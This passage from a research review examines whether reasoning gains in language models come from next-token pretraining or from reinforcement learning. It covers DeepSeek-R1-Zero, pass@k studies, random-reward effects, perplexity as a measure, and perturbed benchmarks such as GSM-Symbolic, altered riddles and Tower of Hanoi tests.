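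*Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) tries to measure directly how much of the improvement from later training is superficial. The method extracts the shallow changes that later training made to a model and adds only those to the base model. These changes reproduced a large share of the improvement, especially on tests of safety and toxic language, but not all of it.

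One difficulty is that "knowledge" and "capabilities" have no agreed meaning here. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) points out that supporters of the hypothesis appeal to different facts: that a model needs little data to adapt, that few of its parameters need to change, or that a good prompt can get good performance without any training. The paper proposes a definition based on algorithmic information theory, which measures a task's complexity by the length of the shortest program that performs it. This definition replaces a yes-or-no question with the question of how much has to be added to a base model before it performs well.

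### What reweighting can do

The ideal solution to the preference objective multiplies each answer's reference probability by $e^{r/\beta}$, so an answer with zero probability stays at zero. This result is much weaker than the claim people sometimes draw from it, that reinforcement learning can't add abilities.

Suppose the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and the reference model solves a problem with probability $p$. The ideal trained model solves it with probability

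$$p^* = \frac{p\,e^{1/\beta}}{1 - p + p\,e^{1/\beta}}$$

Training multiplies the odds of success by $e^{1/\beta}$, which is about 55 at β = 0.25 and about 22,000 at β = 0.1. If the model solves the problem once in a thousand attempts before training, the ideal success rate after training is 5% at β = 0.25 and 96% at β = 0.1.

The exception for zero probability rarely applies, because a standard language model gives every possible token a nonzero probability. In practice, though, the model has to produce a correct answer before training can reinforce it. If the model solves a problem once in a thousand attempts, about 98% of batches of 16 attempts will contain no correct answer. If it solves the problem once in a billion attempts, training on that problem alone would almost never have a correct answer to reinforce.

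But models train on many problems and use the same parameters for all of them, so practice on one problem can improve performance on another. If a problem takes ten steps and the base model gets each one right 30% of the time, it completes all ten about six times in a million, so even a thousand attempts would probably fail. If practice on shorter problems raises the success rate of each step to 90%, the model solves the long one about 35% of the time. The base model already got each step right fairly often, so whether the improvement counts as a new ability or better use of an old one depends partly on how "ability" is defined.

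### Reinforcement learning on checkable answers

The clearest case of training on verifiable rewards alone is DeepSeek-R1-Zero. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek trained it from a base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, without example answers or human rankings. The company gave the model problems in mathematics, coding and logic, and instructed it to write out its reasoning before its final answer.

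For each problem, the model writes a group of attempts, and an automatic check rewards the correct ones. There is also a reward for putting the reasoning and the answer in the right places. Nothing grades the reasoning itself. The training software then compares each attempt's reward $r_i$ with those of the rest of the group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{standard deviation}(r)}$$

Suppose the problem is to find the smallest prime factor of 8,633, and 4 of 16 attempts correctly answer 89. Counting only the reward for correctness, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so $A$ is 1.73 for a correct attempt and −0.58 for a wrong one. The update raises the probability of every token in the correct attempts and lowers it for every token in the wrong ones, while limiting the size of each change and applying a KL penalty. If all 16 attempts fail, or all succeed, the rewards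 are equal and the model learns nothing from the problem.

A correct attempt may include useless steps, and the update makes those more likely too. But over many problems, steps that tend to lead to right answers appear more often in the rewarded attempts, so training strengthens them overall.

DeepSeek measured progress on the 2024 AIME, a selective mathematics competition in which every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. The base model got 15.6% of the questions right on average. After reinforcement learning, R1-Zero got 71.0%, or 86.7% when its most common answer from 64 attempts at each question was counted. A later version of DeepSeek's paper, published in *Nature*, gives 77.9% instead of 71.0%. R1-Zero had the same architecture and next-token training as the base model, so the added stage must account for the rise.

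R1-Zero's answers also grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands, and the model more often rechecked its work and tried other approaches. DeepSeek said this behaviour emerged from the reward. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Zichen Liu and colleagues, 2025) found that the base model already wrote such reflections before reinforcement learning. The paper also traced some of the extra length to the algorithm, which divides each attempt's contribution to the update by its length. A long wrong answer therefore gets a smaller penalty per token than a short one, so wrong answers tend to get longer.

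How much this stage adds depends on the model it starts from. DeepSeek ran similar reinforcement learning on a smaller base model, Qwen2.5 32B, which then reached 47.0% on the same AIME. Another copy of that model reached 72.6% after simple fine-tuning on solutions written by DeepSeek-R1, the successor to R1-Zero. That fine-tuning minimises the ordinary log loss, so next-token training can produce strong reasoning when the text is full of good reasoning. In this case, though, the text came from a model trained with reinforcement learning.

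### New ability, or easier access to old?

A base model that solves 15.6% of AIME questions at the first attempt may solve many more if it can keep trying. Researchers measure this with pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts is correct. For a problem that a model solves with probability $p$,

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k$$

and the score on a test is the average over its problems. A model can improve at pass@1 and get worse at pass@100. Take a test with two problems:

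| | Chance of solving A | Chance of solving B | pass@1 | pass@100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 30% | 2% | 16% | 93% |
| Trained model | 90% | 0.1% | 45% | 55% |

The trained model is far more reliable on problem A but has almost stopped finding the solution to B.

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (2025), Yue, Chen and colleagues found this pattern in real models. They compared base models with versions trained on verifiable rewards, across mathematics, coding and visual reasoning. The trained versions solved more problems when each model had one attempt or a few, but the base models overtook them as the number of attempts rose into the tens or hundreds. On one mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters scored about 9 points higher than its trained version at 128 attempts. The base models also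 gave a fairly high probability to the trained models' solutions, which suggests that they could already produce them. Yue and colleagues concluded that this training makes models better at finding solutions they could already produce, but narrows the range of problems they can solve. Fine-tuning on a stronger model's solutions, by contrast, extended that range.

The narrowing doesn't follow from the objective. In the ideal solution above, the probability of success rises on every problem where it is neither 0 nor 1. If a trained model gets worse at problem B, the cause is how training approximates that solution. Attempts at B rarely succeed, so B contributes little to the updates, while updates from problems like A change the parameters that B depends on. The result is therefore evidence about early 2025 methods and doesn't establish a limit on reinforcement learning. Yue and colleagues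 also call for better methods.

Large values of $k$ also make guessing a serious problem. A thousand random guesses from 0 to 999 have a 63% chance of including the right answer to an AIME question. To check for this, Yue and colleagues read some of the base models' solutions to the hardest problems. For most of those problems, at least one solution was sound. Their coding tests are also much harder to pass by luck.

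Xumeng Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, counted an attempt as a success only if both its answer and its reasoning were correct. By this stricter measure, the trained model stayed ahead of the base model on recent AIME questions at every number of attempts they tried. The result depends on another language model to judge the reasoning, and such judges make mistakes, but it suggests that some of the base models' successes after many attempts were correct answers reached through faulty reasoning.

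In the main reply, *ProRL* (2025), Mingjie Liu and colleagues at NVIDIA argued that earlier studies had stopped training too soon and used too few kinds of problem. They trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters for more than 2,000 steps on 136,000 problems in mathematics, code, science and logic puzzles. They kept a KL penalty but periodically replaced the reference model with a recent copy of the model being trained, so that it could gradually move further from its starting point. The trained model usually solved some puzzles that the starting model failed however many attempts it had. The gains in pass@k were largest where the starting model had been weakest. On mathematics problems it could already often solve, the gains at large $k$ were small or absent, much as Yue and colleagues had found.

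DeepSeek had already fine-tuned the starting model on R1's solutions, so it wasn't a base model in this report's sense, and some of the abilities that emerged could have come from those solutions. Even so, the comparison shows that reinforcement learning added something that didn't appear in a large number of samples from the starting model.

A more controlled experiment supports the idea that training can teach a model to combine steps it already knows. In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan and colleagues (2025) invented a set of operations on strings of letters and first taught a model each one separately. They then used reinforcement learning on problems that apply one operation to the result of another. The model got better at problems that chained more operations together than any it had seen in this training. Neither reinforcement learning on single operations nor fine-tuning on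 correct solutions to the two-step problems had this effect. Because the operations were invented, the model couldn't have learned the combinations from the web.

By 2026, developers were running this stage for much longer. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) reports long, "log-linear" gains from reinforcement learning, meaning that performance rises by about the same amount each time the amount of training doubles. Such steady gains count against the idea that this stage only teaches a format, since a model would pick up a format quickly. They don't settle whether the abilities are new, because a model could also spend a long time becoming reliable at things it can already do.

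The evidence suggests that short training on familiar mathematics mostly makes a model more reliable on problems it could already solve some of the time, while longer and more varied training can enable it to solve problems it almost never solved before. Reliability also matters for reasoning, because small error rates add up over a long chain of steps.

### Gains from random rewards

Better scores after training on verifiable rewards don't prove that the model learned from having its answers checked. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with several kinds of reward and tested it on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems.

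| What earned the reward | Gain on MATH-500 (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Correct answers | 29.1 |
| Answers matching the model's own majority vote | 27.1 |
| Specific wrong answers | 24.1 |
| Nothing (rewards were random) | 21.4 |
| The right format | 13.8 |

Random rewards carry no information about the problems, so the model must already have been capable of most of this improvement. Shao and colleagues traced the effect to the limit on the size of each update. The algorithm typically stops rewarding an increase in a token's probability once it has risen by about 20% from its value before the update. A token with a probability of 0.02 reaches that limit at 0.024, but one with a probability of 0.9 can't rise by 20%, so the limit never affects it. With random rewards, increases and decreases would otherwise cancel on average, but this asymmetry makes the model's most common habits even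 more common. When the researchers removed the limit, the reliable gain disappeared.

Before training with random rewards, Qwen2.5-Math already reasoned by writing Python code in about 65% of its solutions. It couldn't run the code, but these solutions were correct more often than the others. The training raised the share of solutions with code above 90%. Llama and OLMo models, which lacked this useful habit, gained little or nothing from random rewards.

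A further explanation, from Mingqi Wu and colleagues' *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025), is that the same Qwen model had evidently seen many of the MATH-500 questions already. When shown the first 60% of a question, it completed the rest word for word more than half the time. On newly generated arithmetic problems that it couldn't have seen, correct rewards improved its accuracy but random rewards didn't.

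The random-reward results cast doubt on many studies from that period that tested a new method only on Qwen models. They are weaker evidence against R1-Zero, which started from a different model and improved by 55 points on a harder test. Strengthening a model's most common habits is also unlikely to explain ProRL's gains on puzzles where those habits always failed.

### How much comes from better prediction?

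*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), by OpenAI's chief scientist, makes the strongest recent case for the first stage. Pachocki argues that the many methods in modern AI mostly "harness" the intelligence that comes from a simpler process, training a predictor on a very large amount of text. To support this, Pachocki published the log-perplexity (log loss) of OpenAI's base models on a sample of the company's own code that the models hadn't trained on.

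GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). Pachocki says groundbreaking results in mathematics began with a model that scored about 0.76. The differences look small because the scores are averages per token. If the unit is nats, as Raschka's *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (2026) describes it, GPT-4 gave the correct next token a typical (geometric mean) probability of 40%, and the later model gave it 47%. Over 100 tokens, the gap of 0.15 per token makes a passage about three million times more probable under the later model.

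The loss has also begun to fall much faster. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, written for the evaluation group METR, fitted two straight lines to the losses of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, seven times as fast. This is surprising because loss usually follows a power law in the computing power used for training, so each further reduction takes more computing power than the last. OpenAI had used such a law to predict GPT-4's loss on the company's internal code before training finished. The steeper fall therefore suggests better methods, a faster increase in computing power, or a fault in the measurement.

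The best argument for the later stages also comes from these data. As Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) points out, the loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. In that time, OpenAI's models went from scoring lower on the AMC 10 than a blank paper would to, by the company's account, answering every question on the 2025 AIME correctly. The post concludes that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training (the stages after next-token training) and the shift to reasoning models, which write long chains of thought before they answer.

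This is consistent with Pachocki's claim. If GPT-4's base model already contained much of what mathematical reasoning needs, and OpenAI took three years to learn how to draw it out, the loss would stay flat while reasoning improved, and "harnessing" would be a fair description. But then the loss alone couldn't explain why GPT-5.2 reasons so much better than GPT-4. According to Aubard (2026), in *OpenAI dévoile ses chiffres internes*, Pachocki also acknowledges that the measure leaves out gains from reasoning while the model is in use. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's reply to Pachocki's article, Kaplan (2026) notes that the loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning. Kaplan writes that this second stage "teaches" models to solve science problems and write code. Kaplan's "teaches" and Pachocki's "harnessing" describe the same improvement from GPT-4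 to GPT-5.2.

### Can one number measure the first stage?

The flat stretch may be partly an artefact of how the models split text into tokens. If a model's total loss on a file is 900 nats and its tokeniser cuts the file into 1,000 tokens, the loss is 0.90 nats per token. A tokeniser with a larger vocabulary might need only 900 tokens, and the loss would then be 1.00 nats per token, although the model predicts the file equally well. O’Shei (2026), in *Perplexity cannot serve as a frontier safety gate*, objects to perplexity as a shared standard partly for this reason.

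OpenAI moved to a larger vocabulary with GPT-4o, and Don't Worry About the Vase reports a concern that the published figures don't correct for it. If they don't, they understate how much next-token training improved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. Correcting them would weaken the contrast between flat loss and rising ability, but probably wouldn't remove it. The larger vocabulary can't explain the fall in 2026 unless OpenAI changed tokeniser again.

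The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the curve's shape is an artefact of the measurement, and OpenAI concedes that the test set is small. The blog describes Ord's explanation as possible but doubtful. Another objection is that code is an unrepresentative test, because developers now include more of it in the training text. A model could therefore get better at predicting code without getting better at anything else.

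Even a perfect measurement of loss wouldn't show which abilities a model has. Eliezer Yudkowsky, in a comment quoted by the same blog, says that nobody predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. Pachocki doesn't claim to know what a model with a loss of 0.68 to 0.70 could do. In principle, a model that never writes the letter Z could be as capable as any other, even though it has infinite perplexity on ordinary text.

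### How much do models improve at the same loss?

That last example comes from Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, which tries to separate the stages statistically. Ivanov took 19 reasoning models with published parameters, released between January 2025 and July 2026, and measured the log-perplexity of the base model behind each one. The measurements used text and code published after the models' training data ended, and corrected for differences between tokenisers. Ivanov then fitted a linear formula that predicts a finished model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, from its base model's log-perplexity and its release date:

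$$\text{score} = a + b \times (\text{log-perplexity}) + c \times (\text{release date})$$

The coefficient $c$ estimates that models improved by 6.9 points a year when the quality of prediction stayed the same. The best open models improved by 13.3 points a year over the same period, so models at a fixed perplexity improved 52% as fast (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). Ivanov got similar results with web text, code or a mixture, which partly addresses the concern about OpenAI's use of code.

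The release date stands in for everything that changed apart from perplexity, including more reinforcement learning, longer chains of thought, better example answers, and solutions copied from stronger models. The estimate therefore doesn't show that later training produced half the gains and prediction the other half. Some of the copied solutions are now also in the text used for next-token training, as in the midtraining mix for Olmo 3. A base model can then learn from the results of another model's reinforcement learning by predicting them. Ivanov is also unsure whether the estimate applies to closed models, which other researchers can't measure.

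Similarly, the timing of progress in the leading models can't isolate one cause. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that progress accelerated around the time reasoning models appeared and companies turned to reinforcement learning. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* adds that models also began to use more computing power per answer over the same few months.

One of the four measures in that analysis, based on the benchmark WeirdML V2, showed no acceleration. The benchmark gives a model five attempts to submit working code for an unusual machine-learning task, without outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that companies hadn't focused their reinforcement learning on problems like these. If that is right, the later stages improved reasoning most on the kinds of problems developers chose to train on.

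## Do the models solve problems unlike those they were trained on?

If reinforcement learning mainly improves reasoning on the kinds of problems developers choose to train on, high scores on those problems are weak evidence of how a model would handle others. Researchers test this by changing details of a problem that shouldn't matter to someone who knows how to solve it, such as the names and numbers, and checking whether the model still succeeds.

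### What a changed problem can reveal

One reason to change the problems is contamination, where a test's questions or answers appear in a model's training text. Most popular tests are on the web with worked solutions, so a model can learn the answers without learning the method. Developers can find and remove exact copies, but paraphrases, translations and near-identical exercises are harder to find.

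Suppose a model has memorised the answers to a share $m$ of a test's questions and solves a share $s$ of the rest. It scores $m + (1-m)s$ on the original questions and $s$ on fresh versions, where memory doesn't help. With $m = 0.2$ and $s = 0.75$, the scores are 80% and 75%. Memory raised the original score by 5 points, but the model still solves three-quarters of the questions it has never seen. Papers tend to emphasise the drop, although the score on fresh versions is the better guide to what the model can do.

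The comparison is fair only if the new question is as hard as the old one. 8,633 is less familiar than 91, but it also takes far more divisions to factor, so a model could fail for either reason. A better replacement for 91 is 133 (7 × 19), which takes the same number of divisions and isn't well known for looking prime.

### Probable and improbable answers

In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) reasoned that a system trained to predict text should do better when the correct answer is probable text, even on a task with a fixed procedure and one right answer.

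One of their tasks was to decode messages in the letter-shift cipher that Prabhakar and colleagues later used, with the 13-place shift that web forums use to hide spoilers. GPT-4 decoded 51% of the messages when the answers were ordinary sentences from news stories but only 13% when they were jumbles of unlikely words, although the procedure is the same for both. Its mistakes could also be fluent. With a rarer shift of 12 places, it decoded "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning" as "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet."

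McCoy and colleagues explain the effect with Bayes' rule:

$$P(\text{answer}\mid\text{message}) \;\propto\; P(\text{message}\mid\text{answer})\;P(\text{answer})$$

If a model has learned the cipher perfectly, the first factor is zero for every answer except the right one, so the answer's probability as text makes no difference. A model that has learned the cipher imperfectly leaves some probability on other answers. Suppose the message fits the true answer 20 times better than it fits a more ordinary sentence, but the ordinary sentence is 100 times more probable as text. The model then gives the wrong sentence five times the probability of the right one. The network needn't compute the two factors separately to behave this way.

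Other tasks gave similar results. GPT-4 reversed a list of words correctly 97% of the time when the result was an ordinary sentence, and 53% of the time when it was an improbable one. It also did better at multiplying a number by 9/5 and adding 32, which converts Celsius to Fahrenheit, than at multiplying by 7/5 and adding 31.

Familiarity clearly affected accuracy, but GPT-4 must have had some method, if an unreliable one, for decoding the 13% it got right, since nobody could guess a jumbled sentence word for word. McCoy and colleagues claim only that some cases are harder for language models than others, and most of their prompts asked for the answer without encouraging the model to write out steps.

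A year later, the same team (McCoy, Yao and colleagues 2024, *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*) tested o1, an early OpenAI model trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering. Its accuracy on the cipher ranged from 47% for the least probable answers to 92% for the most probable. On rare versions of common tasks, such as making an acronym from the second letter of each word instead of the first, o1 did far better than earlier models and about as well as it did on the common versions.

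Some differences returned when the tasks got harder. When every word in a list began with "i", o1 sorted the list into alphabetical order more reliably than into reverse order. The rarer version of a task could also take more tokens even when accuracy was equal. o1 got nearly all the acronyms right whether it used the first or second letter of each word, but it used far more tokens with the second letters. Reinforcement learning seems to have made the procedures more reliable without removing the bias toward probable text.

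### New numbers in familiar problems

The best-known test of this kind for mathematics is *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024), from a team at Apple. The team turned 100 questions from GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, into templates, filled each template with new names and numbers 50 times, and gave the resulting questions to 25 models. They also made harder versions with extra conditions, and versions with an irrelevant remark. The table gives the percentage of questions that four of the models solved.

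| Model | Original questions | New names and numbers | Two extra conditions | An irrelevant remark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 85.0 | 80.7 | 37.5 | 18.0 |
| Gemma2-9b-it | 87.0 | 79.1 | 41.8 | 22.3 |
| GPT-4o | 95.0 | 94.9 | 88.0 | 63.1 |
| o1-preview | 96.0 | 92.7 | 94.0 | 77.4 |

Most models did worse on the new versions, and changing the numbers lowered their scores more than changing the names. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested that language models cannot do genuine logical reasoning and instead try to "replicate the reasoning steps observed in their training data".

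The results for new names and numbers don't support such a broad conclusion. GPT-4o's score hardly changed. o1-preview's fell by 3.3 points, but with only 100 original questions, chance could easily shift its score by 2 points or more. Mirzadeh and colleagues acknowledge that the drops are not statistically significant under a different test that critics proposed, though they defend their own assumptions.

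*The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez, 2026) repeated the experiment with 20 of the open models and accounted for the fact that 50 versions of one question are not 50 independent questions. Accuracy changed by a statistically significant amount in only 8 of the 20 models. The new questions also contained larger numbers on average, contrary to the original paper's claim. After adjusting for this, the change was no longer significant for four of the eight.

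The causes differed between models. Phi-2's drop disappeared when it wrote a program to do the arithmetic, so its difficulty was probably with calculation. For Gemma-2-9b and Mathstral, Długosz and colleagues found no better explanation than patterns learned from the training text, so familiarity probably raised some of the original scores. But Gemma-2-9b still solved 79% of the problems with new names and numbers, which suggests that it can solve new problems.

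The results with extra conditions are harder to interpret because the conditions add steps as well as unfamiliar content. A model that makes occasional mistakes is more likely to make one in a longer problem. The weaker models' scores fell by more than a few extra mistakes would suggest, while o1-preview's score barely changed.

### Remarks that have no bearing on the answer

In one problem from *GSM-Symbolic*, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's are a bit smaller than average. The total is 190, but o1-mini subtracted the five small ones and answered 185. When another problem mentioned that prices had been 10% lower the year before, o1-preview made a similar mistake and took 10% off today's prices.

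These errors look like pattern matching. School problems rarely include a number the solver doesn't need, and "but five of them" usually introduces something to subtract. For most models, putting eight solved versions of the same question in the prompt didn't help. But readers normally assume that a writer mentions something for a reason, and Mirzadeh and colleagues gave no human scores for comparison.

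*A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility* (2026) compares the effect of misleading remarks with that of harmless filler containing the same numbers. When models wrote out their steps, the filler lowered accuracy by 5.2 points, and the misleading remarks lowered it by about twice as much. Filler without numbers had no measurable effect. So roughly half the loss from the misleading remarks came from having an extra number in the problem, and the rest came from how the models interpreted the remark.

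Irrelevant remarks affect models trained for reasoning less, but still lower their accuracy. In *DAGGER* (2026), reasoning models lost 14 to 20 points when Bangla problems contained irrelevant information, while some ordinary models lost up to 41. The reasoning models also used about five times as many tokens. *BanglaMATH* (2025) reports that Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3 lost about 20% of their accuracy when a problem contained two irrelevant details.

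Bangla is much rarer than English in training text, so the losses may be smaller in English. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) tested models in English and found that longer reasoning didn't make Claude Sonnet 4, o3 or o4-mini less accurate on grade-school problems with irrelevant details.

### Puzzles that grow

Researchers can also vary a problem by making it larger while keeping the rules the same. Shojaee and colleagues (2025), also at Apple, did this with four puzzles in *The Illusion of Thinking*. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The same short procedure solves the puzzle for any number of disks.

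Reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved small puzzles and did better than ordinary models on medium ones. On larger puzzles their accuracy fell to zero, a "complete accuracy collapse" (quoted in Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, 2026). As the puzzles neared the size at which accuracy collapsed, the models also began to reason for less time, although they had tokens left. Giving them the procedure for solving the Tower of Hanoi didn't help much.

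Alex Lawsen replied in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025). One of his objections was that the models had to list every move, which could take more than the 64,000 tokens they were allowed. A tower of $N$ disks takes $2^N - 1$ moves, so at about ten tokens per move, the list for 13 disks needs over 80,000 tokens. The objection holds for puzzles that large, but accuracy had already collapsed at around eight to ten disks, where the list needs at most about 10,000 tokens.

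The scoring may also make the collapse look more sudden than it is. One wrong move makes the whole solution count as wrong, and each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves. A model that gets each move right 99.9% of the time would solve 88% of puzzles with seven disks, 36% with ten and 2% with twelve, even though its reliability at each move never changes. Occasional errors like these would also explain why supplying the procedure helped so little, since a model can be given the procedure and still make a mistake while carrying it out. They don't explain why the models reasoned for less time on harder puzzles, unless the models were avoiding a very long list of moves.

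Lawsen correctly objected that some versions of another puzzle, the river crossing, are impossible. Pairs of people must cross in a small boat, with restrictions on who may be together. With six or more pairs and a boat for three, there is no solution, yet the test counted every attempt at these versions as a failure. But models also failed with three pairs, a puzzle that takes only 11 moves. Shojaee and colleagues suggested that the models had seen few examples with more than two pairs.

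In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Dellibarda Varela and colleagues tested only river crossings that have solutions, and models solved some with more than 100 pairs. But on the Tower of Hanoi, models still failed at about eight disks even when they could work through the puzzle a few moves at a time, so the design of the original test doesn't fully explain the models' failures.

Lawsen also asked models to write a program that prints the moves for 15 disks, and their programs were correct. This is weak evidence of reasoning, because many programming textbooks contain the same program.

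### Riddles without the trick

In *The Riddle Riddle*, Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) took 30 familiar riddles from the web and changed a few words in each to remove the trick. In one riddle, a cowboy rides into town on Friday, stays three days and leaves on Friday, which is possible because Friday is his horse's name. In the altered version he leaves on Monday, which can be explained by counting the days.

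Nine models answered each item ten times, and a hundred people answered six items each. The table's last column gives the share of the original riddles that a model could complete almost word for word after seeing the first 40% of each.

| | Original riddles solved | Altered riddles solved | Originals recalled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.7% | 34.6% | 43% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.0% | 86.0% | 43% |
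| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 43.3% | 30% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 74.8% | 57.4% | 10% |
| Average of nine models | 84.9% | 50.7% | |
| People | 50.5% | 80.5% | |

In 90.8% of their errors on the altered riddles, the models answered as if there were a trick. The better a model remembered a riddle, the more likely it was to solve the original and the less likely it was to solve the altered version, which is good evidence of pattern matching.

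But the models answered with extended reasoning switched off and were told to give one definitive answer with a one-sentence explanation. The study therefore measured quick answers, and the models might do better with time to reconsider. Gemini 3.1 Pro remembered as many riddles as Claude Opus 4.6 and still solved most of the altered ones, so remembering the original riddle doesn't always lead to a wrong answer.

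The comparison with people is also uneven. Fascendini and colleagues excluded trials where the participant already knew the riddle, whereas the models had plainly learned many of them. Someone who has heard the cowboy riddle a dozen times might also blurt out that Friday is the horse. Asking "How is this possible?" about something ordinary suggests a trick to any reader.

### Which inferences count as correct?

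For some problems, the right answer depends on which standard of reasoning is applied. In *Are Large Reasoning Models Good Everyday Reasoners?*, Ozeki, Ando and colleagues (2026) assembled 200 short arguments in ten patterns and labelled each by whether it is valid in textbook logic and whether people would accept it in everyday life.

The two standards can conflict. In textbook logic, an "if" statement is true whenever its first half is false, so "2 + 2 does not equal 5" implies that if 2 + 2 equals 5, there is a blue car outside. Hardly anyone would accept this inference in conversation. Conversely, most people who hear "You may have cake or fruit" conclude that they may have cake, but this doesn't follow in standard systems of logic.

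The team tested four open reasoning models and three ordinary ones. The reasoning models were nearly perfect where the two standards agreed, but tended to follow the textbook where the standards conflicted. On arguments like the one about the blue car, they gave the everyday answer almost 0% of the time. Ordinary models that wrote out their steps often matched everyday judgement better, even when they came from the same base model. Asking the models to use common sense moved their answers only part of the way towards everyday judgement, while asking them to use formal logic had a much stronger effect.

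Ozeki and colleagues count the textbook answers as a failure of everyday reasoning. They may be one in a chat assistant, since a user who asks whether something follows usually wants the everyday answer. But they are poor evidence that the models can't infer. A model that accepts the argument about the blue car is applying a rule regardless of the argument's content, which is the ability that the tests with ciphers and word problems are meant to detect. These patterns are standard examples in logic courses, however, so the results don't show that the models can apply the rule to unfamiliar problems.

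### Errors that people make too

Most of these tests treat sensitivity to irrelevant content as a sign that a model isn't reasoning. In *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, Studdiford and Lupyan (2026) asked whether people would pass such tests. They gave 142 people and 46 models short everyday scenes, each with a blank and two possible ways to fill it. In one scene, a painting is north of Ali, and it is still north of Ali after Ali turns around.

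People chose the right completion 71% of the time on average, compared with 90% for DeepSeek-R1 and 87% for GPT-5.2. People did better when the object to the north was a distant city (64%) than when it was something nearby, such as a painting (58%), though the reasoning is the same. Many models also did worse with nearby objects. Gemma 4 12B scored only 61%, but its answers matched people's best, with a correlation of 0.89 between its results and human accuracy across kinds of question.

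When told that coffee is on the table and Ali turns on the stove, 79% of people correctly said that the coffee gets colder. When stew replaced the coffee, fewer than 1% answered correctly. Carelessness can't explain all of these mistakes, because people in a second group often repeated their errors, and sometimes defended them, when a question they had missed came up a second time later in the session.

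More than 99% of those participants made the mistake about the stew, but they can see it once someone points it out, and many of them can follow a proof. The mistake shows that a system didn't make the right inference on that occasion, not that it can't reason. To show that it can't, researchers would also need to find that it fails when it has time, clear instructions and a reason to check its answer.

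Shared errors don't establish that models reason as people do, either. Next-token training rewards reproducing writers' mistakes, so a good predictor of human text might share human errors however it works internally. Studdiford and Lupyan found that simple word statistics couldn't explain the match between model and human errors, but a large model can learn much more about writers than those statistics capture. DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5.2, which were more accurate than people, matched the human errors less closely.

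To look for the cause, the researchers intervened inside open models, starting with Gemma 4 12B. They worked on its attention heads, which carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. While the model read one scene, they replaced a head's activity with its activity from a slightly different scene. Some differences between scenes reversed the correct answer, such as "north" to "south", while others swapped an object that shouldn't matter, such as a painting for a mountain. This showed which heads responded mainly to the relation and which responded mainly to the content.

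Studdiford and Lupyan then switched off heads of each kind. Switching off the content-sensitive heads weakened the match with human answers far more than switching off random heads did. Switching off the heads that tracked the relation weakened it less than switching off random heads did. The pattern was similar across 15 models. Studdiford and Lupyan conclude that people and language models both rely heavily on pattern matching for everyday problems, though they don't deny that either can represent abstract relations.

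The interventions are better evidence about the models than about people, because they were done only on the models. They also don't cover GPT-5.2, whose internals are private. The content-sensitive heads tended to be in earlier layers, where damage can disrupt all later computation. The random heads came from anywhere else in the network, so part of the difference may be due to position.

### Problems that nobody had solved

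An unsolved mathematical problem is a much stronger test of whether a model can go beyond its training, because no training text contains the solution. If the proof is in a language such as Lean, a program can check that every step follows from the ones before it. This avoids relying on a reader who might mistake a persuasive argument for a correct one, though people must still confirm that the formal statement matches the problem they meant to state.

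One such problem concerns the Fourier transform, which breaks a signal into its frequencies and is used in nearly all digital audio and imaging. The fast method in use since 1965 takes about $n \log n$ operations for a signal of $n$ numbers, and many researchers suspected no method could do better. In October 2026, OpenAI published an algorithm found by AI that takes very slightly fewer operations (Scott Aaronson, *The Mathocalypse*, 2026). In November, the company settled how many operations are needed in the standard model of such calculations, with a proof checked in Lean. *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims* (Andreas Maier, 2026) gives the number as about $n\sqrt{\log n}$.

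For a million numbers, the logarithm (to base 2) is about 20 and its square root about 4.5, so the new method needs less than a quarter as many operations, ignoring constant factors. The proof also establishes that no method of this kind can do better, which requires ruling out every possible one, including those nobody has thought of. The training text must contain the $n \log n$ method thousands of times, so a system that only repeated the most familiar answer would have given that one.

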